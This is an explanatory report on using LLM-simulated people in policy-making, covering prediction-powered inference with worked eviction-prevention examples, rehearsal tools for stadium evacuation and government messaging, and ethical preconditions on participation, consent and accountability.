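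If 10% attend and 30% of them would have gone to court, the largest possible effect is 3 percentage points, so the session would have to work every time to break even. If 40% attend, the limit is 12 points, and the session needs to work only a quarter of the time. The city could learn which case is closer from a few weeks of real bookings.

When arithmetic leaves a wide range, comparing several models can show which assumptions matter. The city might run the simulation with three LLMs, write a simple rule based on past attendance, and ask its caseworkers for a forecast. Agreement among the LLMs alone is weak support because they learned from much the same text. It can be more useful to find where the forecasts differ. If the LLMs predict a drop of 5 points and the attendance rule predicts 1, the city knows it has to measure attendance. Ye and colleagues would also expect the city to list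 the assumptions that nobody varied.

The last resort is to pilot the policy, but the Lucas critique applies to pilots too. If the city quietly pays off the debts of 500 randomly chosen tenants, landlords have no reason to file sooner, because they don't know whose debts will be paid. The pilot would then miss the response that could raise the cost from $1.5 million to $2.4 million. A better design covers whole districts, announces the scheme in advance and runs long enough for landlords to react. Before each stage, the analyst should write down how many notices the simulation predicts. If it predicts 100 notices in the first district and the courts record 160, the city should find out why before adding a second district.

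## Correcting simulated results with human data

Once the city surveys real tenants or runs a pilot with them, it can base its estimate on their data and use the simulated answers to make that estimate more precise. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call this a mixed subjects design, in which human responses are the gold standard and LLM predictions are extra information that may be wrong. It uses a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

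Treating an LLM's predictions as real human answers is risky even when the LLM is accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which predictions were right 90% of the time, yet the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors can cause this if they are more common in one of the groups a researcher wants to compare.

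### How a biased LLM can give an unbiased estimate

Suppose the city wants to know what share of its 50,000 tenants would book an advice session. It has a record of each tenant's age, debt and household, so an LLM can predict an answer for every one of them. The city also asks 1,000 randomly chosen tenants. The basic estimate is

average prediction for all tenants + average of (real answer − prediction) for the surveyed tenants.

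In this invented example, the predictions average 60% for all tenants and 62% for the 1,000 in the survey, but only 41% of those 1,000 say yes. The predictions for the surveyed tenants are therefore 62 − 41 = 21 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all tenants is 60 − 21 = 39%.

If a worse LLM predicted 10 points more for everyone, the average prediction would be 70%, the average error would be −31 points, and the estimate would still be 39%. The errors can also differ between tenants. A random sample contains each kind of tenant in the right proportion on average, so the second term corrects the average error of the first, whatever the LLM predicts. Ordinary calibration, which fits a simulation's outputs to past data, doesn't guarantee this.

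The same sum can be written as 41 + (60 − 62) = 39, which makes the LLM's contribution clearer. By chance, the survey seems to have reached tenants who are slightly keener than average, so the estimate moves down by 2 points.

### How far to adjust

Moving the estimate by the full 2 points makes sense only if the predictions follow real answers closely. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a tuning parameter, λ:

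estimate = average real answer + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the people surveyed).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the LLM, and setting it to 1 gives the basic estimate. With λ = 0.5, the city's estimate is 40%. The best λ is roughly how many points real answers rise, on average, for each one-point rise in predictions, and the researcher can estimate that number from the survey. If predictions and real answers are equally spread out, that number is the correlation between them, ρ.

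With the best λ and unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate (its standard error squared) is

variance with people alone × (1 − ρ²).

If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real answers, they explain a share ρ² of the variation in those answers, and only the rest adds uncertainty. A survey of *n* people that uses the predictions is therefore as precise as a survey of *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²) people without them. With a correlation of 0.5, the city's survey of 1,000 tenants becomes as precise as a survey of 1,000 ÷ 0.75 = 1,333, and its margin of error shrinks from 3.0 points to 2.6.

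| Correlation between predictions and real answers | What 1,000 people are worth with λ = 1 | What 1,000 people are worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 556 | 1,010 |
| 0.3 | 714 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,263 |

The middle column assumes that predictions and answers are equally spread out. Tuning matters because, when their correlation is below 0.5, the basic estimate is less precise than one from the human answers alone. The basic estimate is still unbiased, but the predictions add more noise than they remove.

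### Correcting the results of an experiment

To estimate a policy's effect, the city needs a trial in which it offers the session to some tenants at random. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, adapt the method to such trials. In one version, the LLM predicts what each person would do with the policy and without it, and

effect = average simulated effect + average error with the policy − average error without it,

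where each error is the real outcome minus the prediction. Take the earlier simulation in which court cases fell from 31% to 26%, while among real tenants they fell from 30% to 28%. The simulated effect is −5 points, the error with the session is +2 and the error without it is −1. The corrected effect is −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 points, which is the true one.

Using both predictions for each person helps cancel some of the LLM's errors. If the LLM overestimates a particular tenant's reliability, it will probably do so in both conditions, and subtracting one prediction from the other removes the error. Van Loon and Kanopka also allow a separate λ for each condition, in case the LLM predicts one condition better than the other.

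An even simpler approach is to add the LLM's predictions to the regression that researchers already use to adjust for participants' characteristics, which requires no new formula or extra simulated people. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach and tests it on two experiments with 600 people each, which compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a detailed profile.

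| How the researchers used the predictions | Organ donation: effect | Organ donation: variance | Green energy: effect | Green energy: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 points | – | 25 points | – |
| In place of each person's unobserved choice | −28 points | 49% lower | −20 points | 13% lower |
| As a correction with λ = 1 | 7 points | 36% higher | 27 points | 8% higher |
| In a regression | 4 points | 3% lower | 25 points | 14% lower |

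In the second row, the LLM filled in what each person would have chosen under the other wording. This made the estimates look more precise but gave them the wrong sign. The regression used the same flawed predictions without harm. They helped little for organ donation, where their correlation with real choices was only about 0.13, and more for green energy, where it was about 0.37.

### Dividing a budget between people and predictions

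Predictions are cheap, but they still use money that could pay for human answers. Van Loon and Kanopka's software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best plan buys answers from 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 others. It is about as precise as a study of 1,900 people, although the budget would pay for only 1,000 if it all went to human answers.

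This illustration uses invented data in which predictions have correlations of 0.64 and 0.77 with real outcomes in the two conditions. If the correlation were 0.13, as in the organ donation experiment, 970 people plus the predictions would give no more precision than 987 people alone, so the city would do better to spend everything on people. Giving up 3% of the human sample improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.17. Van Loon and Kanopka therefore recommend a small pilot to measure the correlation before setting the budget.

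The same reasoning applies to a survey with many questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed number of human answers among the questions before collecting any. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) suggest using early interviews to see which estimates are already precise enough, then moving interviewers to the questions and groups that models predict badly.

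### Savings on real data

*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the larger savings. Its hybrid estimator, H-AIPW, starts with a standard estimate that uses only the experiment's own data, including participants' characteristics. It then makes another estimate with each LLM's predictions and averages all the estimates, using the weights that give the lowest variance. If the LLMs predict badly, most of the weight goes to the standard estimate.

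The researchers applied it to published survey experiments, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. With samples of 75 people, it matched the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20% fewer participants. With the larger samples they tried, of up to 200 people, its variance was only 2% to 3% lower than the standard estimate's. A larger experiment has enough data to show how participants' characteristics relate to their answers, so the LLM adds less.

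Most other results are smaller. Hullman and colleagues summarise two, one from the original mixed subjects study and one from a test on social surveys by Krsteski and colleagues. The table converts each study's result to the same scale.

| Study | Human data | What 1,000 people were worth with LLM predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas | Up to 1,128 |
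| Krsteski and colleagues | 100 answers, in tests on two large surveys | Up to 1,140 |
| Wei and Zhu | 83 outcomes in two American surveys | About 1,027 on average |
| Arbour and colleagues | Organ donation experiment | 1,028 |
| Arbour and colleagues | Green energy experiment | 1,167 |
| Arbour and colleagues | 5,000 users in a test of a search engine's ranking | 1,013 |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues | Survey experiments with 75 people | Up to 1,250 |

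Ordinary data often help more than an LLM's predictions. In the search test, adjusting for each user's past behaviour cut the variance by 15.5%, compared with 1.3% for the LLM's predictions. Wei and Zhu found that standard statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys made a sample of 1,000 people as informative as one of 1,122 on health questions and 1,075 on opinions. The city should therefore start with its tenants' payment records, and add an LLM if it improves on them.

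An LLM is most useful for a new question, when no earlier answers exist to train a statistical model on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model needed answers from nearly 1,000 people to do as well.

Hullman and colleagues fairly object that a researcher with enough human data to measure the LLM's errors may already have enough to answer the question. Whether the extra work is worth it depends on what each participant costs. In a trial that offers 5,000 tenants a $60 session, a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual outcomes would give the same precision with 9% fewer tenants. That would save 450 sessions, or $27,000, and the predictions would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. For a short online survey, the saving might not pay for the analyst's time.

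### Conditions for a valid correction

The correction depends on a representative human sample. If the city reaches only tenants who answer the phone, it measures the LLM's errors for those tenants and uses them to correct the results for everyone. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not fix this kind of gap in a survey. Their own analysis used weights to make the survey and the census records represent the same population, and a city with an unrepresentative sample would at least have to do the same.

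The human data must also measure the outcome the city wants to estimate. If the 1,000 tenants only say whether they would book a session, the city gets a more precise estimate of what tenants say they would do, not of court cases.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that predictions must not depend on the answers used to correct them. Suppose the builder tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best fits the 1,000 surveyed tenants. That prompt's errors will tend to be smaller for those tenants than for the other 49,000, so the correction will be too small. The builder can avoid this by choosing the prompt with one group of surveyed tenants and measuring its errors with another. The prompt and LLM version must also be the same for all tenants, since otherwise the measured errors come from a different simulation than the one being corrected.

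Finally, the sample has to be large enough to give a stable correction for each group the city reports on. If the survey includes only 15 tenants over 80, the correction for that group is an average of 15 errors, and the usual confidence interval may be too narrow.

### Why the method cannot certify an untried policy

Correcting a simulated policy effect requires a human sample that includes people who have experienced the policy. Before any tenant has had an advice session, the city can measure the LLM's error without the session (−1 point in the example) but not its error with the session. If the city assumes that the two errors are equal, they cancel, and the formula for experiments gives a "corrected" effect of −5 − 1 + 1 = −5 points. This is the same effect the simulation predicted, and two and a half times the true effect. Surveying all 50,000 tenants would not help, because none of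 them has had a session.

The city might borrow that number from a similar policy, such as an earlier offer of budgeting classes. This could improve the forecast, especially since LLMs often overestimate effects, but it replaces a measurement with the assumption that the LLM makes the same error about both policies. The guarantee no longer applies, and a confidence interval that leaves out this assumption will be too narrow.

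A pilot measures the simulation's error, but only for the policy as the pilot delivers it. If experienced caseworkers run the first sessions and the city later hires new ones, the correction still applies only to sessions run by experienced caseworkers. Likewise, if the city pilots debt relief without telling landlords, adding simulated predictions would narrow the margin of error, but the result would still leave out how landlords would respond.

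## Using simulations to rehearse and find blind spots

Until tenants have had advice sessions, the city can't measure how wrong its simulation of those sessions is, but it can still use the simulation to rehearse the launch. Officials could run the plan with simulated tenants, watch where it goes wrong, and fix it or ask real tenants about the problem. Such a run supports only the two most modest of the six claims, that a question is worth asking or that a plan has a weak point. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) cites the modeller Joshua Epstein's list of sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, which include training practitioners and discovering new questions.

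### How to tell whether a rehearsal worked

The simplest way to test whether a simulation finds blind spots is to have the caseworkers list every problem they expect before the run. During the run they note each new problem, and afterwards someone checks it against the plan, the building or a few real tenants. The city should also ask an LLM directly what could go wrong, without simulating anybody. Suppose the simulation raises 20 new problems and 5 turn out to be real. If the LLM's direct answer includes 4 of those 5, simulating the population has added only one.

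Rare problems take many runs to find. If a failure occurs in a share *q* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 60. More runs don't help with a failure that the software can't represent. For example, if the builder gave the city's phone line unlimited capacity, no run will show it jamming.

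To test whether the simulation is useful for training, the city could show a recording of it to half of its caseworkers, chosen at random, and see whether they handle a practice day better than the others.

### Sixteen months with an emergency team

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) gives the fullest account of a rehearsal with real officials. From May 2024 to August 2025, the Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with five people responsible for a university's emergency planning and crisis communication, who made no promise to act on any simulation. The planners usually started from the previous year's plan and discussed improvements around a table. After each major event, they wrote an "after-action report" on what had worked and what had failed.

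After some interviews, the researchers built five versions.

| Version | What it simulated | How the emergency team responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 students discussing a lockdown message online | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 students leaving a simplified stadium | Asked for aisles, bottlenecks, disabled attendees, volunteers and realistic announcements |
| 3 | 3,000 agents in a more realistic stadium, with volunteer coordinators | Used recordings to train real coordinators |
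| 4 | Nearly 13,000 agents, now including families | Agreed that the ordinary exit looked right |
| 5 | The same crowd facing severe weather or a bomb threat | Adopted two changes and sent a third for review |

The first version failed because much of the real conversation in an emergency happens in private channels that the team can't see. So the team switched to the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch the crowd.

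Mistakes in the early versions helped experts remember what they knew, which Li and colleagues call a "fix-it" response. When all the agents walked at the same speed, one specialist asked about people who need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that every graduate brings perhaps two relatives, and a colleague added that families would arrange to meet at a landmark such as the goalpost. Nobody had mentioned these reunions when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. A rough sketch on paper might have drawn out some of the same knowledge, and the study had no comparison group to show how much the simulation added.

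In May 2025 the researchers watched the real ceremony. More than half the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. After the researchers added families to the simulation, an ordinary exit took about 20 minutes, as it does in reality, and crowds formed in similar places.

This match is only modest evidence. The researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching the same ceremony, so it was not an independent test. GPT-4.1 decided where agents wanted to go and wrote their messages, but fixed rules moved them around the stadium. A conventional crowd model might have reproduced the 20 minutes equally well, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

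The missing families also show a risk of training people with an unfinished simulation. The coordinators at the May ceremony had trained with recordings of version 3. The recordings showed students colliding on their way to distant exits, which helped the team see where volunteers should stand, but they didn't show the crowding around the family seats.

### What the university changed

In the last version, the researchers measured how long it took 80% of the agents to leave. Moving the coordinators, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23.0% in severe weather, probably because that exit is close to where students and families get in each other's way. Opening it also helped in the bomb scenario, unless the bomb was near that exit.

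The team changed its standard procedures so that they differ by type of emergency and so that coordinators learn to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one part of the stadium. The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review. The police take command in a bomb threat or a shooting, which limited what the team could change on its own.

In one case, the team used the simulation to choose between two options, not just to find blind spots. A specialist suggested an exit behind the stage, the researchers simulated it, and the team dropped the idea because it was slower in the simulation than the northwest exit. The decision was easy to reverse, but choosing between exits requires better evidence than raising a question for discussion.

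None of these changes has been tested in an emergency, so nobody knows whether they would make people safer. Li and colleagues describe a "trust bootstrap", in which officials who have seen a simulation reproduce a routine event become willing to use it for emergencies. This explains why the team trusted the simulation, but not whether they were right to. The way people stroll out after a ceremony is weak evidence of how they would behave when frightened, so the 20-minute match can't confirm the 23%. The university could partly check that figure by opening the northwest exit after an ordinary ceremony and timing the crowd. The researchers also suggest checking whether coordinators trained with the simulation act differently in drills.

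They expect the approach to work best for recurring events that people can observe, where the officials control what they might change and the results are practical, such as waiting times. Long-term climate adaptation and online misinformation mostly don't meet these conditions. The work also took both sides a great deal of time, and it was done at a single university.

### WhatIf: changing the simulation while it runs

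*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) turns this work into a tool that officials can operate themselves. It simulates 12,278 people at the ceremony. A user can move a coordinator, block a path or rewrite an announcement, then go back to an earlier moment and try something else. The user can also click on an agent to see the reason it gave for its last decision, or interview it. The tool queries a small LLM only about agents whose situation has changed, so most rounds take about a second.

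Five professionals from the same emergency team tried it. Three of them had taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. After a guided tornado exercise, each planned alone for an active shooter, and then three of the five planned together. In the individual shooter sessions, they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes.

Their most important discovery was that, under some conditions, there was only one accessible exit, so people who needed a ramp would have to cross the whole field during a shooting. The team knew that some people need ramps, but it had not traced their route across the field and had not raised the problem in its tabletop exercises. This is the best kind of result for a rehearsal because anyone can confirm it with a map, however unrealistic the agents are. Officials should keep such a finding confidential until they have fixed the problem, since an attacker could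 use it.

The agents did behave unrealistically, gathering in orderly groups while a shooter was in the stadium. One participant interviewed some of them and concluded that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Another found the agents' answers too similar. An LLM also generates the agents' explanations, so they may be plausible but wrong. A builder can test this one by switching off the group discussions and checking whether the agents scatter.

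The group's joint plan had the fewest simulated deaths in the study. That is weak evidence for the plan, because the simulated crowd didn't behave like a real crowd under fire. The simulation also left out underground tunnels and entrances that could serve as emergency exits.

Participants rated the tool's usability at 70.7 out of 100 on average, with individual scores from 46.7 to 86.7. The study did not compare the tool with an ordinary tabletop exercise, so participants might have found the same accessibility problem by studying a good map for an hour. Li and colleagues state that the tool's outputs are not forecasts or recommendations.

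### Echo: trying out a government message

Singapore's Echo applies the same idea to words and pictures. GovTech Singapore illustrates the need with a British government poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. It showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children, while the only man sat on a sofa. The government withdrew the poster within days. Focus groups can catch such mistakes, but organising them and analysing the results can take months, so agencies can't test every draft.

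An officer pastes a draft into Echo, and personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to it. In one trial, the draft announced a $2 billion addition to a scheme that helps employers pay for raises for workers earning up to $3,000 a month. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another persona, the "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally once the three years of support ended. An officer might answer the first objection by explaining the support more clearly, but better wording may not be enough to answer the second, which is about the policy itself.

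The owner's objections reflected what employers had said in earlier focus groups, so Echo was relaying known concerns. This is useful when those findings would otherwise stay with the agency that paid for them. Echo is less likely to reveal a concern that no focus group has raised.

GovTech's rule is that personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions". Officers should use them to prepare better focus groups, not to hold fewer focus groups. Officers could also evaluate Echo by recording which objections the personas raise, then counting how many come up in the real focus groups and how many important objections from those groups the personas missed.

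### When a simulated focus group is acceptable

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. A party first has to decide what the group is for. If it wants to learn how people form and justify their opinions in conversation, it needs real people, however low the stakes. Simulation is acceptable only for narrower tasks, such as comparing drafts of a message or looking for weaknesses in one, and the requirements for these tasks rise with the harm a wrong answer could do.

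| Stakes | Example | Minimum basis for the personas | Role of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | An LLM prompt alone | Suggest ideas and a rough shortlist |
| Medium | Drafting answers to common questions | Data on real people, ideally with a quick check by some of them | Inform choices that are easy to reverse |
| High | Paid advertising | A simulation that real people have helped to correct | Suggest what to test next on real people |

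Under these rules, the city could use simulated tenants to narrow ten letters down to three, but not to find out why tenants fear their landlords.

The ban on simulating open conversation is based on several known weaknesses. Novelli and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents from opposing political camps drifted towards the LLM's own norms, and another in which simulated focus groups repeated themselves and soon ran out of new ideas. Novelli told Karpas that LLMs imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, although outliers often change other people's minds. This is a serious weakness when looking for blind spots, because an unexpected objection may well come from an unusual person.

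When simulations are cheap, a faction within a party could commission one after another until it gets the answer it wants, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". To prevent this, they recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, and that someone inside the party have the power to demand a new simulation or a human focus group.

Simulations take hours and human focus groups take weeks, so busy staff will tend to choose simulations. After several campaigns, they may lose the skill of telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. The researchers accept that a party with no tradition of focus groups has less to lose and may even gain. They based their rules on reasoning about known weaknesses and on principles of regulation, so it is an open question whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions.

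### How the interface affects trust

Even with a well-labelled simulation, officials who meant to explore can end up looking for a prediction. In Schelling's segregation model, a user can change how many similar neighbours each household wants, run the model many times, and see where segregation begins. With LLM agents, a user typically describes a situation and reads the reply. Chen argues that this question-and-answer format makes a simulation feel like a crystal ball. Officials then judge each answer on its own by whether it is correct, which nobody can know in advance for most policy problems.

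Chen draws on a distinction that Steve Bankes made in 1993. In consolidative modelling, researchers combine what they know into one model that stands in for reality. In exploratory modelling, they run many plausible models to see how the conclusion changes with the assumptions. When runs disagree, a consolidative modeller treats this as a fault, while an exploratory modeller looks for the cause.

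Chen offers an argument rather than experimental evidence. The closest support is a study by Stadler and colleagues, in which people who asked an LLM questions reasoned less deeply, even when its answers were accurate. WhatIf, which lets users branch and compare runs, offers a small test of the remedy. Across the five individual shooter sessions, participants went back and branched only three times, and one said she sometimes forgot that she could inspect the agents. Providing the features may not be enough, so session leaders should schedule time for comparing runs.

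Chen would judge an exploratory tool by whether it raised considerations the user had not expected, and whether changing the conditions made a meaningful difference. This test is too lenient, because a false alarm can also be unexpected, and many runs can share the same error. If agents in every run wait for their friends before fleeing, comparing the runs will not show what happens when people panic. Chen concedes that exploration can create false confidence as easily as insight. The Carnegie Mellon team's officials took no interest in exploring until they had something they could check.

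### Do vivid stories mislead officials?

WhatIf's users relied on individual agents more than on totals, and the study concludes that examples of single agents would persuade colleagues better than statistics. But an official may remember one simulated person trapped in a stadium and forget that the exercise was exploratory.

The evidence that stories sway officials is mixed. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes research on accounting decisions in which anecdotes had an overwhelming influence even alongside better statistics. Elected officials also relied more on stories than on statistics in some experiments, but other trials with policymakers found little or no difference. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a randomised trial of briefs on obesity, stories had a stronger emotional effect on American local policymakers,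 but overall their reactions to the different briefs did not differ significantly. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* reports that policymakers were about equally likely to say they would use a brief built on data or on stories, with averages of 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5.

Averages can hide opposite preferences between groups. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* reports a test of several kinds of brief in which legislative staff preferred stories and legislators preferred statistics. In *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, adding personal stories to an invitation even seemed to reduce attendance at a briefing, although severe flooding during the study may have affected the result.

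None of these studies used simulated people, and most measured only what officials said or whether they turned up. They don't show whether the label "exploratory" keeps a vivid simulated story from swaying people. Caution is still warranted, because a simulated tenant's story, unlike a real tenant's, is not evidence that what it describes ever happened.

The best protection against being swayed by one vivid transcript is to show many different runs together. Suppose the city simulates the launch of its advice sessions 40 times. The phone line jams in 22 runs, hardly anyone calls in 11, and a rumour that the letter is a scam spreads in 7. An official who reads only a gripping transcript about the rumour will worry about scams. An official who sees one transcript of each kind, with the counts, is more likely to ask why the runs differed. Someone should pick each transcript at random from the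 runs of its kind, because the simulation's builder will be tempted to pick the most dramatic. The counts also need a warning that 7 out of 40 is how often the rumour spread in this simulation, not the chance that it would spread in the real city.

Giberson mentions that encouraging people to argue against anecdotes and putting people in a more scientific frame of mind partly reduced the influence of anecdotes. The city could do both by asking one official to argue that each simulated problem comes only from the prompt, and another to say what evidence would settle the question. For the scam rumour, the city could get that evidence by showing the letter to a dozen real tenants before the launch and asking who they think sent it.

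## Participation, accountability and misuse

Showing the letter to a dozen tenants would tell the city what they think of it, but it wouldn't give them a say in whether the city sends it. Simulating tenants doesn't give them a say either, however realistic the simulation is. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that closing the walk-in advice offices would save $1 million a year and lead to 40 more evictions, nearly all of recent immigrants. Whether the saving is worth the evictions depends on what the city owes those tenants, which an accurate prediction can't settle.

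*Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on LLMs and moral judgment, points out that people have political standing as well as opinions. A persona can produce an opinion that a tenant might hold, but no tenant chose it to represent them. The essay concludes that affected people must be able to correct how an LLM represents them, challenge the weight it gives to different views, and take part in the institutions that act on its output.

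Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, try to turn this principle into rules. In their view, neither technical skill nor good intentions justify relying on a simulation, because an accurate one can serve harmful ends and a well-meant one can be wrong. They set three preconditions for using simulations in consequential decisions:

- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.
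- Do not simulate people without their participation.
- Do not simulate without accountability.

Their argument, written for a workshop in April 2026, is ethical and political. They did not test whether simulations that meet the preconditions lead to better decisions.

### Simulations of marginalised groups

The usual worry is that LLMs predict some groups less accurately, as Smith found for Black adults, but Luo and colleagues are more concerned about predictions that look right. Suppose a simulation predicts that immigrant tenants seldom apply for housing benefit. If officials have spent years turning them away, the low application rate results from discrimination, but in a policy document it looks like a fact about immigrants. It also has more authority than an openly discriminatory argument because it seems to come from a neutral method.

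Comparing a simulation with past data won't reveal whether discrimination has distorted the data. In a hypothetical city, 1,000 immigrant households are eligible for a benefit, and 400 would apply each year if officials treated them like everyone else. Officials discourage half of those 400, so the records show 200 applications a year. A simulation calibrated to the records predicts 200, and the city hires enough staff to process 200. Long queues then keep the number from rising, and the next year's records match the prediction. Luo and colleagues conclude that historical data on such a group cannot serve as neutral ground truth, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

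The claim that no independent ground truth exists is slightly overstated. The city could randomly choose some eligible households, assign them newly trained caseworkers, and count how many apply. The result would not depend on how officials treat applicants now, although it would still reflect the distrust caused by years of refusals.

They argue that a simulation predicting behaviour by race, income, immigration status, disability or a similar characteristic should play no significant role in a decision unless it meets three requirements. Its builders must check it against both past records and the experiences that members of the simulated group report. The calibration data must come from a process in which the group took part. The builders must also disclose where the model omits differences within the group or ways its members might adapt to a policy. In the invented city, the first requirement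 would probably expose the error, because applicants would report that officials had sent them home.

If the builders can't meet these requirements, they should limit the simulation to groups for which they can validate it. The policy record must then include a prominent statement that the results don't apply to anyone else.

Labelling a result "provisional" is not enough, because later users may drop the label. Suppose an analyst uses a simulation to estimate that 12% of immigrant tenants would leave the city if rents rose, and marks the figure as provisional. A year later, the budget office uses the 12% without the label. A contractor then adjusts a new model until it also gives 12%, and reports that the model agrees with the official estimate. The two figures now seem to confirm each other, although neither comes from observing tenants who moved. Luo and colleagues warn that an imperfect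 output can become an established baseline, so that later models inherit its errors. The city could reduce the risk by giving every simulated figure an expiry date and forbidding anyone to calibrate or validate another model against it.

The LLM can also preserve outdated assumptions. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* calls this "value lock-in", meaning that an LLM reflects the norms and attitudes in its training data at a particular time. A city that used the same LLM for years might plan for opinions its tenants no longer hold.

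### Participation and consent

A community can take part in a policy process and shape it with its knowledge and priorities, or others can observe and model the community without involving it. Luo and colleagues call a simulation "extractivist" if it derives value from a community's experience without consent, meaningful participation or anything in return. They also argue that participation has a practical benefit, because members of a community may spot errors that technical reviewers miss. Tenants in debt might notice, for example, that the simulated tenants all answer calls from unknown numbers.

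Asking tenants to comment on finished results is too late to change what the simulation measured. Luo and colleagues therefore require participation at three stages:

1. **Design.** Before anyone builds the model, affected people help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour.
2. **Validation.** The builders compare the results with what the community reports, and count any disagreement as a failure of the model.
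3. **Interpretation.** Before the results inform a recommendation, affected people receive them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.

These requirements are meant to stop a political question from being treated as a technical one. Choosing between spending on rent support and spending on buses involves competing values, and elected councillors have to answer for the choice. If the choice seems to follow from a simulation, power shifts to the modelling team and whoever commissioned the simulation, because councillors who can't question the assumptions have to defer to those who can.

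The rule for validation is too strict, because people can misremember and those who attend meetings may not be typical of their community. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the model wrong.

Consent is harder to define for a simulated group than for a person in a study. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) drew its agents' characteristics at random from census totals, so nobody could identify a real person, and its researchers concluded that they didn't need informed consent. Sampling this way protects privacy, but a policy based on simulated residents affects the real residents even if none of them supplied data. One resident can't consent for the others, so participation has to serve some of the purposes that individual consent serves in an ordinary study.

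Echo, the tool from GovTech Singapore, raises a problem of consent, because what someone said about one policy in a real focus group may shape a persona's reaction to another policy. An agency can address this by asking participants, when it recruits them, for permission to reuse the transcripts.

Some researchers who build or test simulated people also warn against using them to avoid consulting real ones. *CityReal* (2026), which simulates city life, recommends using simulated residents to complement, not replace, participatory design, in which real residents help shape a plan. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) warns that organisations could use unvalidated simulations to bypass real participation, which would spread the simulations' biases.

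### Accountability and the right to contest

If the city closes its advice offices and the simulation turns out to be wrong, the developer can blame the city for misusing it, and the city can blame the developer for building it badly. Luo and colleagues suggest that simulations are politically appealing partly because they spread responsibility in this way.

It can also leave people without a legal remedy. American law offers some protection when a policy's effects fall hardest on a protected group, but to use it, people need a decision they can trace to an identifiable actor. If no document shows who chose not to report results for disabled tenants separately, or why, disabled tenants who lose access to advice would have trouble finding anything to challenge.

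Luo and colleagues' third precondition requires an official record that names who made each important choice, including who commissioned the simulation, selected the scenarios and validated the results. Whoever commissioned the simulation must not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the outcome. Affected people must also have a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use. Without one, nobody could enforce the requirements for participation if a city ignored them.

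One advantage of simulations is that an objector can ask for a new run with a different assumption, such as a phone line that closes at five, and get the result within days. To allow this, the city would have to publish its prompts and settings, accept objections for a fixed period, and answer them before the council votes.

Private projects often keep some of their material confidential. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) simulates how users would respond to decisions its partners are considering. Its research software is public, but partners' materials and individual case records remain confidential. A company may have good reasons for this, but if officials did the same for a public decision, people could not tell from the software alone which scenarios the officials had chosen to run.

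### When the same simulation can help or harm

Luo and colleagues illustrate misuse with two pairs of examples.

| Simulated population | Helpful use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| People at a large event | Find weak points in an evacuation plan before an emergency | Help an attacker cause more disruption and injury |
| Immigrants in a country | Compare how support policies affect work, education, housing and health care | Help a government find the enforcement strategy that excludes the most people, or justify unequal treatment of some nationalities |

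Both uses in each pair rely on the same technology, but they differ in who uses it and what power they have over the people it represents. Better validation doesn't reduce the danger of misuse, because a more accurate simulation is more useful for both purposes.

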